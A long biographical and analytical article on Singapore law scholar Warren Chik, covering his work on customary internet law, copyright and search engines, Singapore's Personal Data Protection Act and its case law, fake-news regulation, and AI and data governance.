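# Warren Chik: Singapore legal scholar of information technology and data protection

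## Legal training, government service and early internet law research, 1996–2012

Warren Bartholomew Chik is a Singapore legal scholar of information technology law, data protection and the regulation of artificial intelligence. He is an Associate Professor of Law at the Yong Pung How School of Law at Singapore Management University (SMU) and directs the SMU Law Academy. Before he became an academic, he spent seven years as a government lawyer. His most ambitious early idea about the internet was that online custom could become law, which draws on the international law he practised in that job.

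Chik earned an LLB with second upper honours from the National University of Singapore in 1996, according to his profile on the academic repository bepress, *About Warren Bartholomew Chik*. He then earned a master's degree in international and comparative law, with distinction, from Tulane University in New Orleans. He took a second master's, in international business law, at University College London on a British government Chevening scholarship, finishing in 2004 with merit. The curriculum vitae that Singapore Management University (2026) publishes also lists his admission as an advocate and solicitor in Singapore, an attorney in New York and a solicitor in England and Wales.

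His first employer was the Attorney-General's Chambers, which prosecutes crime in Singapore and gives the government legal advice. He was a deputy public prosecutor from 1996 to 1998, presenting the state's case in criminal trials and appeals. He then served until 2003 as a state counsel in the international affairs division, a role that involves representing Singapore abroad and advising on its international obligations. According to Transnational Dispute Management's *Warren Bartholomew Chik*, an author profile from his first years at SMU, he took part in negotiations on bilateral trade agreements and represented the government in forums on boundaries, aviation and maritime law, extradition and terrorism. He also earned the Tulane degree and qualified for the bar in Singapore and New York during these years.

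SMU appointed him assistant professor in 2005 and promoted him to associate professor in 2013. Some older profiles still give the junior title.

Chik began publishing before he took up his academic post, at first on subjects close to his government work. His article on the legal implications of airline alliances came out in 2000, and the *Singapore Academy of Law Journal* reprinted it the next year. In 2002 he published his first long piece on the internet, a guide for online merchants to the rules American courts use to decide whether they can hear a case against a business that trades online. He also wrote about arbitration, the private settlement of disputes outside the courts. He contributed yearly notes on it to the *Singapore Year Book of International Law* from 2005 to 2007 and argued for sports arbitration in Singapore. His list of publications includes nothing on arbitration after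 2007.

A series of articles on specific internet problems replaced it. In 2005 he wrote about Singapore's proposed anti-spam law, asking in the subtitle whether the country was losing the war before the battle had started. Chik (2006), in *The Lion, the Dragon and the Wardrobe Guarding the Doorway to Information*, compared how Hong Kong and Singapore protected privacy online (his curriculum vitae dates the article to 2005). In 2008 he published a comparison of cyberstalking laws across several countries and an argument for harmonising the rules on who owns and controls domain names.

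Chik wrote increasingly about copyright. With Giorgos Cheliotis and two other co-authors, he studied how people were using Creative Commons licences, which are standard licences that authors use to let others share their work. He was also a founding member of the movement's Singapore branch. Another 2008 article, "Better a Sword than a Shield", proposed turning fair dealing, the rule that excuses some unlicensed uses of a work, from a defence into a statutory right. Chik was concerned that digital locks, and the laws against breaking them, prevented users from benefiting from fair dealing. He also sat on the law reform committee of the Singapore Academy of Law from 2006 to 2011 and co-wrote a report on online gaming.

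### Custom as a source of internet law

Spam, domain names and online copying had all become common before legislators decided what to allow. In November 2009, Chik presented a paper on such delays in lawmaking at a conference in Malta on legal, security and privacy issues in information technology, where it won the best academic paper award. *Computer Law and Security Review* published the full version in two parts the following year.

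Chik (2010) opens *‘Customary Internet-ional Law’* by complaining that the law on electronic dealings develops late and piecemeal. National statutes differ, although the dealings cross borders. Treaties are kept to the lowest common denominator so that more states will sign, and they bind only the states that do. People who link to someone else's website, or click past its terms of use, cannot be sure of their legal position. Chik wants one more source of law beside the existing ones, to fill gaps and to help judges interpret statutes that lack detail. He finds the view that the internet should govern itself too simple, since so many online transactions have a physical end, such as the delivery of a parcel.

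His model is customary international law, which arises from the conduct of states and needs no treaty. A practice becomes custom when states follow it widely and persistently, out of a sense of obligation that lawyers call *opinio juris*. Judges and scholars then identify the rule. A state that has objected to the practice all along can avoid being bound by it.

Part 2 of *‘Customary Internet-ional Law’* (2010) adapts customary law to the internet. Chik first decides whose behaviour counts. He ranks ordinary users highest, followed by the companies that run and design online services, and gives governments a mostly supervisory role. Among users, those who take part in a practice count most, so a norm about social networking would come from people on social networks.

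The next question is whether the practice is widespread. It need not be old, because online transactions are so fast and numerous that volume, repetition and reach can replace long duration. Chik expects "near instant custom" to be the norm.

Belief is harder to show because users rarely say that they regard a practice as binding. He proposes presuming that people who go along with a practice have consented to it. A clear government policy to the contrary, such as a law that makes the practice a crime, can rebut this presumption. So can an objection from society or an identifiable part of it, even if the objectors put up with the practice because they have no real alternative. A successful objection exempts the group that made it and may weaken the claim that the custom holds across the whole internet.

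Under Chik's scheme, custom would rank below written law in most conflicts, so a new treaty would override an older custom. But if a custom developed after a treaty and the treaty had fallen into disuse, the custom would prevail. Chik admits that this is controversial because it puts the habits of the mass of users above the decisions of governments. He proposes that states recognise the whole scheme in a charter, ideally under the United Nations.

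When he applies the method to actual practices, some of his conclusions are firmer than others. Search engines and browsers have to store copies of web pages to work well, and he argues that custom had made this legitimate before copyright statutes included an exception for it. In his view, a site's terms of use do not bind visitors who merely land on the front page, but they do bind those who go further into the site after reasonable notice of the terms. That rule rests at least as much on ordinary contract doctrine as on observed user behaviour. Nearly everyone objects to spam, which suggests a custom against it, but some legislatures have passed opt-out laws that in effect permit it, and Chik concedes that such laws may override the custom.

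The problem with the scheme is that it treats silence as consent. Many people accept an online practice because a dominant company has left them little choice, so the company could make law by designing a product. Chik recognises this risk and calls those who write the code an "alternative sovereign". His best reply is that the scheme requires belief as well as practice. A company can influence what people do more easily than what they think, so this requirement limits its power, and a group that resents a practice can defeat the presumption while still using the service. Governments can also intervene with legislation.

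That is a decent answer in principle, but in practice it leaves objectors with the burden of proving what a scattered crowd of users thinks. Chik offers no survey of attitudes and says more empirical research is needed to establish how widely people observe and accept these norms. American lawsuits over linking, framing (showing another site's page inside one's own) and hidden keywords peaked in the early 2000s and then declined, which he reads as a possible sign of acceptance. The decline could equally mean that website owners had learned to block framing with a few lines of code, a remedy he mentions in a footnote.

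### What search engines should owe copyright holders

The article on custom left internet intermediaries for later study. These are companies, such as search engines and social media platforms, that carry or organise other people's content. Chik's 2010 list ranged from access providers and content hosts to news aggregators and peer-to-peer networks. Many countries give such companies a "safe harbour", a statutory immunity from liability for what others put online, often on condition that they take down infringing material when notified.

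*The Google Conundrum* (Chik, 2011) uses Google as a test case for safe harbours, which are based on the assumption that an intermediary does not control the material it handles. That assumption fit Google less and less because the company had started making copies itself.

Part one of the article concerns image search, where the copies are thumbnails. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Internet Search Engines*, a US federal appeals court held in 2003 that a search engine's display of thumbnails was fair use, and a district court later found that Google's display of stored web pages did not infringe copyright. Fair use is an American defence under which courts weigh the purpose of a use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market.

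Part two dealt with books, which were a harder case. In 2004 Google began scanning the collections of partner libraries without first asking the authors, though copyright owners could ask to have their books removed. Authors and publishers sued in 2005 and reached a settlement with Google in 2008. It was still awaiting court approval when Chik was writing.

Chik analysed the project's scanning of whole books into a database separately from its display of a few lines around a user's search term. No safe harbour covered the scanning, because Google was doing the copying itself and nobody had put the books online beforehand. The American exception for libraries did not apply either, since it allows only a single copy made with no commercial aim. Chik thought the scanning was unlikely to qualify as fair use, but that the display of short extracts probably would.

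He drafts a new immunity for the scanning. A service could copy information to archive or index it, and would owe the copyright owner nothing, if it acts quickly to delete the copy when the owner asks and keeps the archive reasonably secure against intruders. A companion clause covers the display of information in an index or catalogue. He would rely on fair use for extracts from books, with more factors for a court to weigh. These include whether the use is transformative (adds a new purpose), whether the size or resolution of the copy sets it apart from the original, and whether the user acted in good faith and took proportionate steps to protect the work. Showing substantial parts of a book in copyright would still require a private agreement.

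Chik would accept a specific exception in the copyright statute as an alternative to the immunity. The copyright owner has to overcome an immunity before a lawsuit can proceed, whereas the company has to prove that it qualifies for an exception. With an exception, the threat of a suit alone may stop a small company from trying. This is the same distinction between sword and shield as in his 2008 article, except that the search engine now has the sword.

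Copyright owners objected that protection is automatic and anyone who wants to copy a work has to ask first, whereas a removal procedure lets the copying go ahead and leaves the owner to stop it. Chik's best reply is that an owner can send a removal request far more easily than a search engine can find and ask the owner of every book in a library. For "orphan works", whose owners nobody can trace, asking is impossible. He adds that readers never see the full scanned copy, so it does little damage to sales and may even bring the book new buyers.

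The reply is convincing for orphan works and for much that is out of print, but much weaker for a current title whose publisher is easy to find. The case for an opt-out is strongest for works whose owners cannot be traced, yet those owners are the least likely to use one. Chik's remedy is an independent body that would license orphan works, collect royalties at a fixed rate and pay owners who later proved their claim. Without any new statute, the American courts went further than he had expected. In 2015 the federal appeals court in New York held that both the scanning and the extracts were fair use.

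A similar question about who is responsible for a copy arose in Singapore, where the broadcaster MediaCorp claimed that RecordTV's internet-based video recorder infringed its copyright in television programmes. The trial judge agreed. In *2010 SGCA 43* (2010), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered whether a court faced with an unclear statute should favour the owner's private rights or the public's interest in useful technology, and ruled for RecordTV. Chik and his SMU colleague Saw Cheng Lim offered alternative arguments on the case's three issues in *Where Copyright Law and Technology Once Again Cross Paths* (Saw and Chik, 2011): copying, communication to the public, and authorising infringement by others. A year later, in *Opportunity Lost?* (Chik and Saw, 2012), they argued that the fair dealing defence would have been the better ground for excusing RecordTV.

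In October 2012, Chik presented a paper on Singapore's Personal Data Protection Bill at a conference in Athens. He published it as a journal article the following year.

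## Interpreting Singapore's data protection law, 2012–2022

On 15 October 2012 Parliament debated the Bill that Chik discussed in Athens, and on 20 November it enacted the Bill as the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA). The main data protection rules took effect on 2 July 2014. Until then Singapore had rules for particular sectors but no general statute. According to the *Singapore Report* in a comparative volume on internet data protection, Singapore also has no specific right to privacy, so people have to rely on other law, such as confidence and defamation.

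Chik (2013), in *The Singapore Personal Data Protection Act and an assessment of future trends*, compared the new Act (PDPA) with international baseline standards for privacy and with recent legislation elsewhere in Asia. He also examined Singapore's earlier laws and how people and businesses were treating personal data in practice. The second half of the article covered likely reforms in Singapore and abroad. Chik also discussed a clause under which other statutes prevail over the PDPA where they conflict. A bank or a hospital therefore has to read the PDPA together with the legislation for its own sector.

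### How the Act works

The PDPA governs how "organisations" collect, use and disclose personal data. The term covers companies, associations and individuals, whether or not they are resident in Singapore. The data protection rules impose no duties on people acting in a personal or domestic capacity, employees acting in the course of their employment, or public agencies. A firm that only processes data for another organisation under a written contract has fewer duties, chiefly to keep the data secure and not to hold it for too long.

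The *Personal Data Protection Act 2012* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2012) defines personal data as "data, whether true or not, about an individual who can be identified". The individual may be identifiable from the data alone, or from the data combined with other information that the organisation has or is likely to have access to. A customer number is therefore personal data if the shop holding it also has the matching list of names. The definition includes false data, which makes sense because the Act also lets people ask for errors to be corrected. Including false data also matters for the false statements that generative AI produces about people, the subject of a 2024 article by Chik. The Act's main rules do not apply to business contact details.

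An organisation needs a person's consent before it collects, uses or discloses their personal data, unless the PDPA or another law allows otherwise. It must first tell the person what the data is for. It cannot make a service conditional on consent to more than the service reasonably requires, and consent obtained by deception is invalid. People can withdraw their consent by giving reasonable notice.

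Organisations often do not ask for consent because the purpose is plain from the situation. Under the PDPA, a person is deemed to consent when he or she voluntarily provides data for a purpose and it is reasonable that he or she would do so. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which enforces the Act, gives the example of a woman who books a taxi by telephone and leaves her name and number. The company may call her when the taxi arrives, but it may not use the number to advertise its limousine service, because she did not provide it for that purpose.

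Even with an individual's express consent, an organisation may use personal data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. It must also consider what a reasonable person would think appropriate in meeting all its other responsibilities under the PDPA. In its guidelines, the PDPC describes this reasonableness standard as objective and expects it to change over time. It suggests that an organisation ask what the individual would think fair. This advice is sensible, but it gives only limited help to a company that wants to know in advance whether a new use of its customer records is lawful.

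### What counts as personal data

Chik wrote his next article, *The Meaning and Scope of Personal Data* (Chik and Pang, 2014), with Pang Keep Ying, an SMU law graduate who was then a trainee at a Singapore law firm. They observe that everything else in the data protection rules depends on the definition of personal data. Most of the exceptions in the PDPA's schedules lift only particular duties, such as the duty to obtain consent. But if information falls outside the definition, an organisation owes no data protection duties over it, not even the duty to keep it secure.

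Under Singapore's Interpretation Act, courts must prefer the reading of a statute that promotes its purpose, so Chik and Pang begin by identifying three aims of the PDPA. The first is to give individuals a right to data protection without imposing excessive compliance costs on business. The second is to recognise a qualified right of organisations to use data, which is meant to make Singapore more competitive and a trusted place to do business. The third is to bring Singapore level with major economies that already have such laws, so that data can flow across borders.

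Chik and Pang then compare two ways of reading the definition of personal data. One is "broad and expansive", and the other balances the interests of individuals and organisations. They prefer the broad reading because they think it serves the PDPA's aims better and gives the concept a clearer meaning. They apply it to each element of the definition: what "data" is, the phrase "whether true or not", when data is "about" an individual, and when an individual "can be identified". In an appendix, they consider whether telephone numbers, email addresses and internet protocol (IP) addresses, the numbers that identify devices on a network, should generally count as personal data.

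Two of the three aims are commercial and do not clearly favour a wide definition, since a business worried about costs would want a narrow one. The stronger argument for breadth is that the PDPA already accounts for business needs in its exceptions and its reasonableness standard. If courts also weighed those needs when applying the definition, they would count them twice. A company would also have to predict how a court would weigh them before it knew whether it had any duties.

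A drawback of a broad reading is that it brings a great deal of technical information within the PDPA. The phrase about information the organisation is "likely to have access" to limits this somewhat. An internet provider can match an IP address to a subscriber, but a small website usually cannot, so the same address may be personal data for the provider but not for the website.

Chik saw this kind of work as temporary. In an interview published three weeks before the main rules took effect, he said he was "filling in the gaps" between the passing of a statute and its enforcement by the courts (Tan, 2014, *Staying On The Right Side Of Information Technology*). He hoped that judges would eventually take up some of the concerns in his research, and that ordinary people would join lawyers and academics in the discussion. He thought that in drafting the new law the government had studied foreign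 models carefully and arrived at "a balanced approach" to individuals' rights and organisations' needs.

### The 2020 amendments and public agencies

The government consulted for several years on changes to the PDPA before publishing an amendment Bill in 2020. By then the state was using two systems to control COVID-19. TraceTogether, a smartphone app, logged who had been near whom, and SafeEntry, a check-in system, recorded where people went.

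Chik (2020), in *Changes to the Singapore Personal Data Protection Act*, asked what the Bill would mean for such measures. Much of the Bill would not apply to them directly, because the PDPA does not bind public agencies. Other laws do, including the Public Sector (Governance) Act 2018 and the Official Secrets Act, and public servants must also follow internal instructions on handling data. Reckless or intentional disclosure without authority is a crime. But a citizen cannot complain or sue under the PDPA when an agency mishandles their data.

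Chik argued that the public sector should meet the same standards as private organisations, "if not even higher" ones, especially for health records and contact data. A list of someone's close contacts can reveal a relationship or a sexual orientation. He asked Parliament to hold agencies to these standards, but did not ask it to bring them under the PDPA.

The most likely reason for a separate regime is data sharing. The 2018 Act provides for formal directions to share information that public agencies hold, and a duty to obtain each citizen's consent first would hinder that sharing. This may justify different rules on consent, but it is a much weaker reason for denying people a regulator to complain to or a claim in court. It also does not answer Chik's point about security and openness after a leak.

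The Bill also widened deemed consent to cover cases where using the data was reasonably necessary for a contract, or where an organisation had notified people and given them a chance to opt out. For pandemic data, Chik wanted opt-in to remain the default, with deemed consent replacing actual consent only where asking was impracticable or might compromise the protection of public health. He had been less cautious ten years earlier in his work on internet custom, where he was willing to presume that people who went along with a practice had agreed to it. The difference is probably due to the change of subject, since someone can lose a job over a health record.

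The version of deemed consent by notification that took effect in February 2021 does not give opt-in consent such priority, because the organisation need not show that asking for consent would have been impracticable. It must first assess whether its plan is likely to have an adverse effect on the individual and take reasonable steps to remove or reduce any it finds. It must then take reasonable steps to make people aware of its purpose and allow them a reasonable period to refuse.

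Chik was more positive about a proposed exception for "legitimate interests", which would let an organisation handle personal data without consent if its interests and the benefit to the public outweighed any adverse effect on individuals. He thought contact tracing could meet this test, and he wanted the same exception in the rules for the health and manpower ministries. He liked that it required organisations to consider the effect on individuals, which the existing exceptions did not. Among those, he singled out "national interest" as vague and undefined. The term is not quite undefined, since the PDPA's list of definitions gives examples such as national defence, public security and essential services, but the list is open-ended, so his complaint about vagueness still has some force.

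One weakness of a balancing test is that the organisation that wants the data applies it first. Chik argued similarly that people may never learn that an organisation has relied on one of the existing exceptions, and that few have the money, time or inclination to take a complaint all the way to court. He expected the same problem with the new duty to report data breaches that cause "significant harm". Ideally, a company would judge harm by each person's circumstances, but he thought it would probably apply a collective standard when deciding whether to notify thousands of people. He hoped that civil society groups would act as watchdogs, and that the law might in time let people demand the erasure of their data.

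### Reasonableness and fair use

Two years later, Chik (2022) published a 48-page article, *The reasonableness standard of compliance in the Singapore Personal Data Protection Act*. He treats reasonableness as the threshold that organisations must meet to comply. He regards the standard's open-endedness as a strength because it can continue to balance individual and commercial interests as new kinds of personal data and new uses for them appear. He examines how the standard has worked across different obligations and forms of data, especially in the rules on consent and purpose.

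To explain the test, he compares it with the objective and function of fair use, the copyright defence he had relied on a decade earlier for Google's display of short extracts from books. The comparison is helpful up to a point, since both doctrines let a court deal with technology the legislature did not foresee, and both depend heavily on context. But fair use excuses copying that would otherwise infringe, whereas the reasonableness standard restricts organisations even when they have consent. American judges also have a statutory list of factors and many past decisions to guide them. The PDPA has no general list of factors for deciding what is reasonable, and in 2022 the courts had decided very little about the standard.

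Chik also stresses keeping the test separate from the concept of "personal data", which is consistent with the 2014 article. If a court could find that information was not personal data because its use was reasonable, the definition would narrow whenever an organisation had a good purpose, and the organisation would no longer have to secure the data or correct errors in it. Keeping the two questions separate allows a harmless use to remain lawful while the data stays protected.

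### The courts and the right to sue

Under the PDPA, anyone who suffers "loss or damage" directly because an organisation has broken the data protection rules can sue. Three months after Chik's article appeared, the Court of Appeal, Singapore's highest court, considered what kind of loss counts. In *Reed, Michael v Bellingham, Alex* (2022), Bellingham had left a fund manager for a competitor and emailed an investor, Michael Reed, at his personal address. He offered new investments for the money Reed was about to receive from the former employer's fund. Reed asked how Bellingham knew about his holdings and what he would do to protect the information, but got no satisfactory answer.

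The High Court had found a breach but no actionable loss. It noted that legislation in Canada, New Zealand, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom expressly mentioned some form of emotional harm, and inferred that Singapore's Parliament had meant to exclude such harm by not mentioning it. The Court of Appeal disagreed and ruled for Reed. The claim arose under the statute, not the general law of negligence and other civil wrongs, so that law's older limits on damages did not automatically apply. SCL's *Emotional distress recognised as a form of “loss or damage”* (2022) reports that the court held that emotional distress counts but loss of control over one's data does not.

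The judges also rejected the former employee's argument that the duties bind only companies, because the PDPA defines "organisation" to include individuals. They relied on the reasonableness standard to conclude that an employer is liable only if it is at fault. An employer with proper safeguards would not necessarily be liable for a rogue employee who made an effort to evade them.

The Singapore High Court examined reasonableness more fully in *Piper, Martin v Singapore Kindness Movement* (2025). In August 2022 Martin Piper complained to the Singapore Kindness Movement that a co-founder of one of its affiliated groups was promoting false and discriminatory material about transgender people in a Telegram chat group. While looking into the complaint, the Movement told her who had made it, first by telephone and then at a meeting. It then blind-copied her on a reply to Piper, and later copied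 Piper on an email to her. She began a harassment case against him, which she later withdrew, and posted about her preparations for it on Facebook. Piper later received threatening messages. He sued the Movement for disclosing his name and email address.

The district judge dismissed the claim because Piper had volunteered his details so that the Movement would investigate, the Movement was entitled to decide how to do so, and Piper could have asked to remain anonymous.

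On appeal, Justice Hoo Sheau Peng agreed that Piper was deemed to have consented. He had given his details for an obvious purpose, and doing so was reasonable because the Movement generally did not handle anonymous complaints. But the consent covered only what the investigation required. The Movement could have put the allegations to the woman without naming Piper, because the complaint was not about anything she had done to him personally. The Movement also wanted to bring the two together, but Piper had not provided his details for conciliation. The judge reasoned that the reasonableness standard would become "nugatory" if an organisation with deemed consent could proceed however it liked. The PDPA's exception for investigations did not apply either, because it requires the disclosure to be necessary.

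This is the sort of ruling Chik had hoped for in 2014, and it keeps reasonableness separate from the definition of personal data, as he recommended in 2022. Nobody disputed that a name and an email address were personal data, and the parties argued about what the Movement could do with them. However, the judgment does not cite Chik. It relies on the text of the PDPA, the parliamentary debate, the PDPC's guidelines and decisions, and earlier cases, so there is no basis for crediting him with the result.

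Piper still lost, because he could not prove a loss that the PDPA recognises. Most of his distress came from the harassment case and the Facebook posts, and the judge held that the woman's own decisions had broken the chain of causation between the Movement's breach and that distress. The evidence showed that the disclosure itself had left him more indignant than distressed. Piper had testified that his distress began around the time of the harassment case, and his lawyers' first letter to the Movement did not mention distress from the disclosure alone. Reed had reason to fear further misuse of his data, but nothing suggested that Piper did, even though the Movement took eight months to answer his lawyers' letter.

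The two halves of the judgment are in tension. The judge found the disclosure unreasonable partly because people may retaliate against those who complain about them, but she held that this woman's retaliation was not likely or obvious enough to make the Movement liable for it. The law can distinguish a risk worth guarding against from one that is "glaringly obvious", but a complainant may then have no remedy for the very harm that made the disclosure wrong. The judge was strict because she did not want trivial breaches to turn into lawsuits, and she noted that the PDPA can be enforced in other ways. Chik had warned in 2020 that few people would pursue a claim as far as the courts. Piper did, and established the breach on appeal, but received no damages.

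## False information, trust in AI and the SMU research centre, 2017–2021

Chik began writing about false information in June 2017, when the *Singapore Law Gazette*, a magazine for the country's lawyers, published his article "Fact or Fake News: The 'Role of Law' for Data Accuracy". The newspaper *Today* picked it up later that month. The PDPA already required an organisation to make a reasonable effort to keep personal data accurate if it was likely to use the data in a decision about the person or pass it to another organisation. But that duty protected the person the data described, not everyone who might be misled by a false news story.

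The government was working on the same problem. The law minister, K Shanmugam, told a media forum on 19 June 2017 that Singapore had reached "an important point" in how it dealt with fake news (*Opening Address by Mr K Shanmugam*). Parliament then appointed a select committee on deliberate online falsehoods. Goh Yihan, dean of SMU's law school, sent it a written submission. In SMU's *Stopping Fake News Could Make Freedom of Speech More Prevalent*, he said the existing legal provisions were "not comprehensive enough".

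From July 2018 to March 2019 Chik led a project called "AI and Fake News: Law and Society", with money from a Singapore Management University (SMU) fund for research on societal challenges. It is the only one of the three research grants on the curriculum vitae published by SMU that he led from the start. His list of publications has no title on false news between 2017 and his 2024 article on generative AI, so the project's results are hard to trace. The change of subject is clearer in his talks. In spring 2019 he gave a keynote address for Yonsei University in South Korea on protecting personal data in an era of AI and big data.

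### Sandboxes and borrowed laws

Before an April 2018 conference in Singapore, Chik told Josh Lee of LawTech.Asia, a website on law and technology, about his general approach to regulation. He was due to moderate a panel there on regulating new technology and speak on another about false information.

He thought the right kind of regulation depended on the field, with strong compliance mechanisms for finance and a softer approach for data. Regulators could also take a legal approach, identifying the legal problems a product may cause and then writing rules for them, as he said Indonesia had done for the mobile payment system of Go-Jek, a ride-hailing company. His example of a technical approach was self-driving vehicles, where regulators have to know what the machine can do before they can write useful rules.

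Chik, who had spent much of his career comparing foreign laws, warned against cherry-picking them because countries balance economic, social and security concerns differently. He thought Singapore could still look at the most advanced countries in each field and adopt what suited it.

He saw promise in the regulatory sandbox for technology that nobody yet understands well. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, had introduced one for financial technology in 2016. A firm with a new product, such as a payment app, applies to test it on real customers. The regulator relaxes particular rules for a fixed period, but not basic duties such as honesty and customer confidentiality. In return it sets limits, such as a cap on the number of customers. The firm reports what happens during the trial, and at the end it must either comply with the full rules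 or stop. By then the regulator has some evidence of which rules the product needs.

Chik asked why a government should "jump ahead" and make laws before it knows what is appropriate. In 2010 he had complained that internet law came too late. The two positions are partly compatible, because a sandbox involves the regulator from the start even though legislation comes later. He told Lee that the method had drawbacks but left them for the panel. An obvious drawback is scale, since a trial with a thousand customers can show whether a payment app loses their money but reveals little about harms that appear only when millions of people use a product, such as the spread of false information.

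### False information and POFMA

Chik opposed confining laws on false information to social media or mass media platforms. Germany had passed such a law in 2017, requiring large social networks to remove clearly illegal posts quickly or face heavy fines. He thought such laws were too narrow for Singapore because "everyone is responsible" for the circulation of information. He thought a solution had to involve telecommunications companies, intermediaries and technology companies, and noted that Singapore's Telecommunications Act already dealt with some transmission of false messages.

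Chik also looked beyond the law, to search engines that let their users check, rank, review and flag content. He liked this because he thought regulation worked better when people took ownership of information. His scheme for internet custom had relied on ordinary users in a similar way. But users' judgments are better evidence of what people accept than of what is true. An organised group can flag a true story as false, and people who share a rumour often believe it. Someone who forwards a rumour may reach a few dozen contacts, whereas a platform's recommendation system can show it to millions. Chik's argument supports giving other people duties as well, but it does little to justify giving platforms no special ones.

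In May 2019 Parliament passed the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), which covers individual speakers as well as platforms, as Chik had wanted. When someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore, a minister who considers it in the public interest to act can order the speaker to publish a correction alongside the statement or take the statement down. The minister can also order a platform to show its users a correction. The Act also creates criminal offences, including making or altering bots (automated programs) to spread falsehoods.

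The main dispute about POFMA is over who decides what is false. *Fake News, Free Speech and Finding Constitutional Congruence*, written soon after the law came into use, cites Shanmugam's assurance that the bill should not affect free speech and was aimed at "falsehoods, bots, trolls, and fake accounts". It lists correction orders from January 2020 against the group Lawyers for Liberty, the online forum HardwareZone and others, and describes continuing scepticism about the law's oversight mechanism.

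In POFMA's favour, a correction order leaves the original statement online and adds the government's reply, and the High Court can set the order aside if the statement was true or was only an opinion. Against it, the minister acts before any court reviews the order, sometimes in response to criticism of the government, and the speaker normally has to comply while the appeal is pending. An appeal cannot challenge the minister's view of the public interest. The critics are right about timing, since winning in court months later does little for a speaker if people have stopped paying attention to the argument. The case for the law is stronger when the error is plain and anyone can check it, such as a false report of a death.

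### The Centre for AI and Data Governance

In January 2018 the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) invited Singapore's universities and colleges to compete for a research programme on governing AI and data. SMU (2018) announced in June that its law school had won S$4.5 million over five years, the school's largest research grant until then. The Centre for AI and Data Governance (CAIDG) opened on 24 September, and Chik's curriculum vitae dates the grant from October.

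The funders wanted research that would inform Singapore's policies and make the country a "global thought leader" on them. CAIDG was also to support a new government advisory council on the ethical use of AI and data, whose job was to encourage companies to adopt AI responsibly. At the launch, SMU (2018) listed eight projects on AI's effects on society, industry and commerce. One was about what makes AI trustworthy and another about privacy. The rest covered the workforce, self-driving vehicles, dispute resolution, financial technology, intellectual property and international trade. The business, information systems and social sciences schools were to contribute alongside the law school.

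Goh was the founding director. Mark Findlay succeeded Goh in 2020, according to the CAIDG newsletter (2020). Chik was a co-investigator on the grant from 2018 and deputy director of the centre from 2019 to 2024, and he later led the grant. As deputy director, he convened and moderated a series of discussions in 2020 and 2021 on data protection in different sectors of the economy.

IMDA funded the centre's research on data rules and also enforced those rules through the PDPC, which is part of IMDA. The funding arrangement gave the researchers access to policymakers, but it could also have made them reluctant to criticise policy. Chik, at least, criticised the PDPA amendment Bill in June 2020 under his title as deputy director.

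### Trust and profiling

On 5 and 6 December 2019 CAIDG held a conference on AI and commercial law, where Chik spoke about consumer trust, organisations' security and government regulation. According to Kareyst Lin's report for SMU, Chik said that "we don't treat AI as god", so people needed something more substantial than faith when their personal data was at stake. He thought it crucial to engage users on the issues, because people fear what they do not know and find it hard to trust.

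The contrast with faith is sensible, but explaining a system to users will not always increase their trust. Someone who learns how much a social network records may reasonably trust it less. Most people also cannot inspect an AI system, however well a company explains it. Airline passengers trust aircraft without understanding the engines because regulators inspect the aircraft and investigators publish the causes of crashes, so their trust rests on evidence they have not examined themselves.

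Chik's main worry was profiling. An AI system may hold a person's name and address, but he said it also "forms its own knowledge of your identity". A social media feed collects data on someone's interests and browsing, builds a profile, and uses it, accurate or not, to choose what to show. In Chik's view, this affects how the person thinks, and AI can therefore mould human behaviour.

Suppose a man reads several articles about depression because his sister is ill. The social network has his name and age because he typed them in, but it wrongly infers from his reading that he is depressed. It moves posts about loneliness and medication to the top of his feed and lets advertisers of sleeping pills reach him. He opens some of these posts because he sees them first, and the system counts each click as evidence that the inference was correct. After a few weeks he is reading much more about depression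 than he would have chosen to, and he may start to wonder about his own health. The system has helped to make its mistaken inference come true, and the data now appears to confirm it.

The PDPA helps him only partly. The wrong guess is probably personal data even though it is false, and he can generally ask to see what the company holds. But since the 2020 amendments took effect, the duty to correct errors has not applied to "derived" personal data, which an organisation works out from other personal data. He could correct his age but could not insist that the company correct its guess about his health.

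How far profiling changes people is less certain. A feed directly controls what its users see, but their beliefs also depend on their friends, other reading and existing opinions. Lin's report mentions no study that Chik relied on for the stronger claim.

Other speakers at the session concentrated on consent. Alvin See presented a paper by their SMU colleague Yip Man, who observed that most people do not read the terms and conditions under which they hand over data, so their consent is not genuine. A contract also binds only its parties, so a third company that receives the data owes the user nothing under it. David Llewelyn, the moderator, asked whether someone who accepts an online contract without reading it has really agreed to all its terms. These points are a problem for Chik's hope of building trust by engaging users, because people who skip the terms may skip the explanation too.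 Yip also considered building privacy into systems, which requires less effort from users, but warned that companies that profit from data have little interest in doing it well.

### AI as a tool and data as property

Chik also saw AI as a way to protect personal data. In *Using AI to manage personal data*, an April 2020 SMU City Perspectives article about his research, he predicted that organisations would increasingly use AI to comply with the PDPA, since the duties can be complex in a large company. He wanted public authorities to use it too, for example to detect breaches of privacy. They would have to decide how far to let such a system run by itself and when a human should step in or reverse its decisions. A system that imposes penalties by itself would need much closer supervision than one that flags suspected breaches for an official to investigate.

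AI had an immediate use in contact tracing during COVID-19. Chik (2020) discussed the use of AI to manage pandemics and its implications for personal data in *Coronavirus*, a short essay first published in the *Singapore Law Gazette* that May.

The conference papers became a book in 2021. Introducing the book in *AI, data and private law*, Chan and Yip (2021) present private law, which includes contract and property, as a "first-draft" framework for regulating new technology. Chik's chapter, *The future of personal data protection law in Singapore* (2021), has a different title from his talk and makes a more radical proposal, to treat personal data as a kind of property.

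According to Duarte's (2022) review of *AI, Data and Private Law*, Chik started from owners' powers to exclude other people and to control what they own. He found equivalents in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. People can exclude others by refusing consent or having their data erased, and can exercise control by moving their data from one company to another. A property right also binds everyone, which Chik thought would strengthen protection. He acknowledged that Singapore's legislature had not provided for such a right.

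A property right would solve the problem Yip had raised about contracts, because a third company would have to respect it without having agreed to anything. But the PDPA already places duties on any organisation that obtains personal data, so a property right would improve less on existing law than on contract. It would add the most protection against those the PDPA does not bind, especially public agencies, if Parliament let people enforce it against the state.

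Duarte objected that people can have control without ownership. In European law, control over personal data is a fundamental right to decide how others use it, and a right can bind everyone without being a property right. Duarte conceded that the PDPA may not treat data protection as a fundamental right, which makes property more attractive in Singapore than in Europe.

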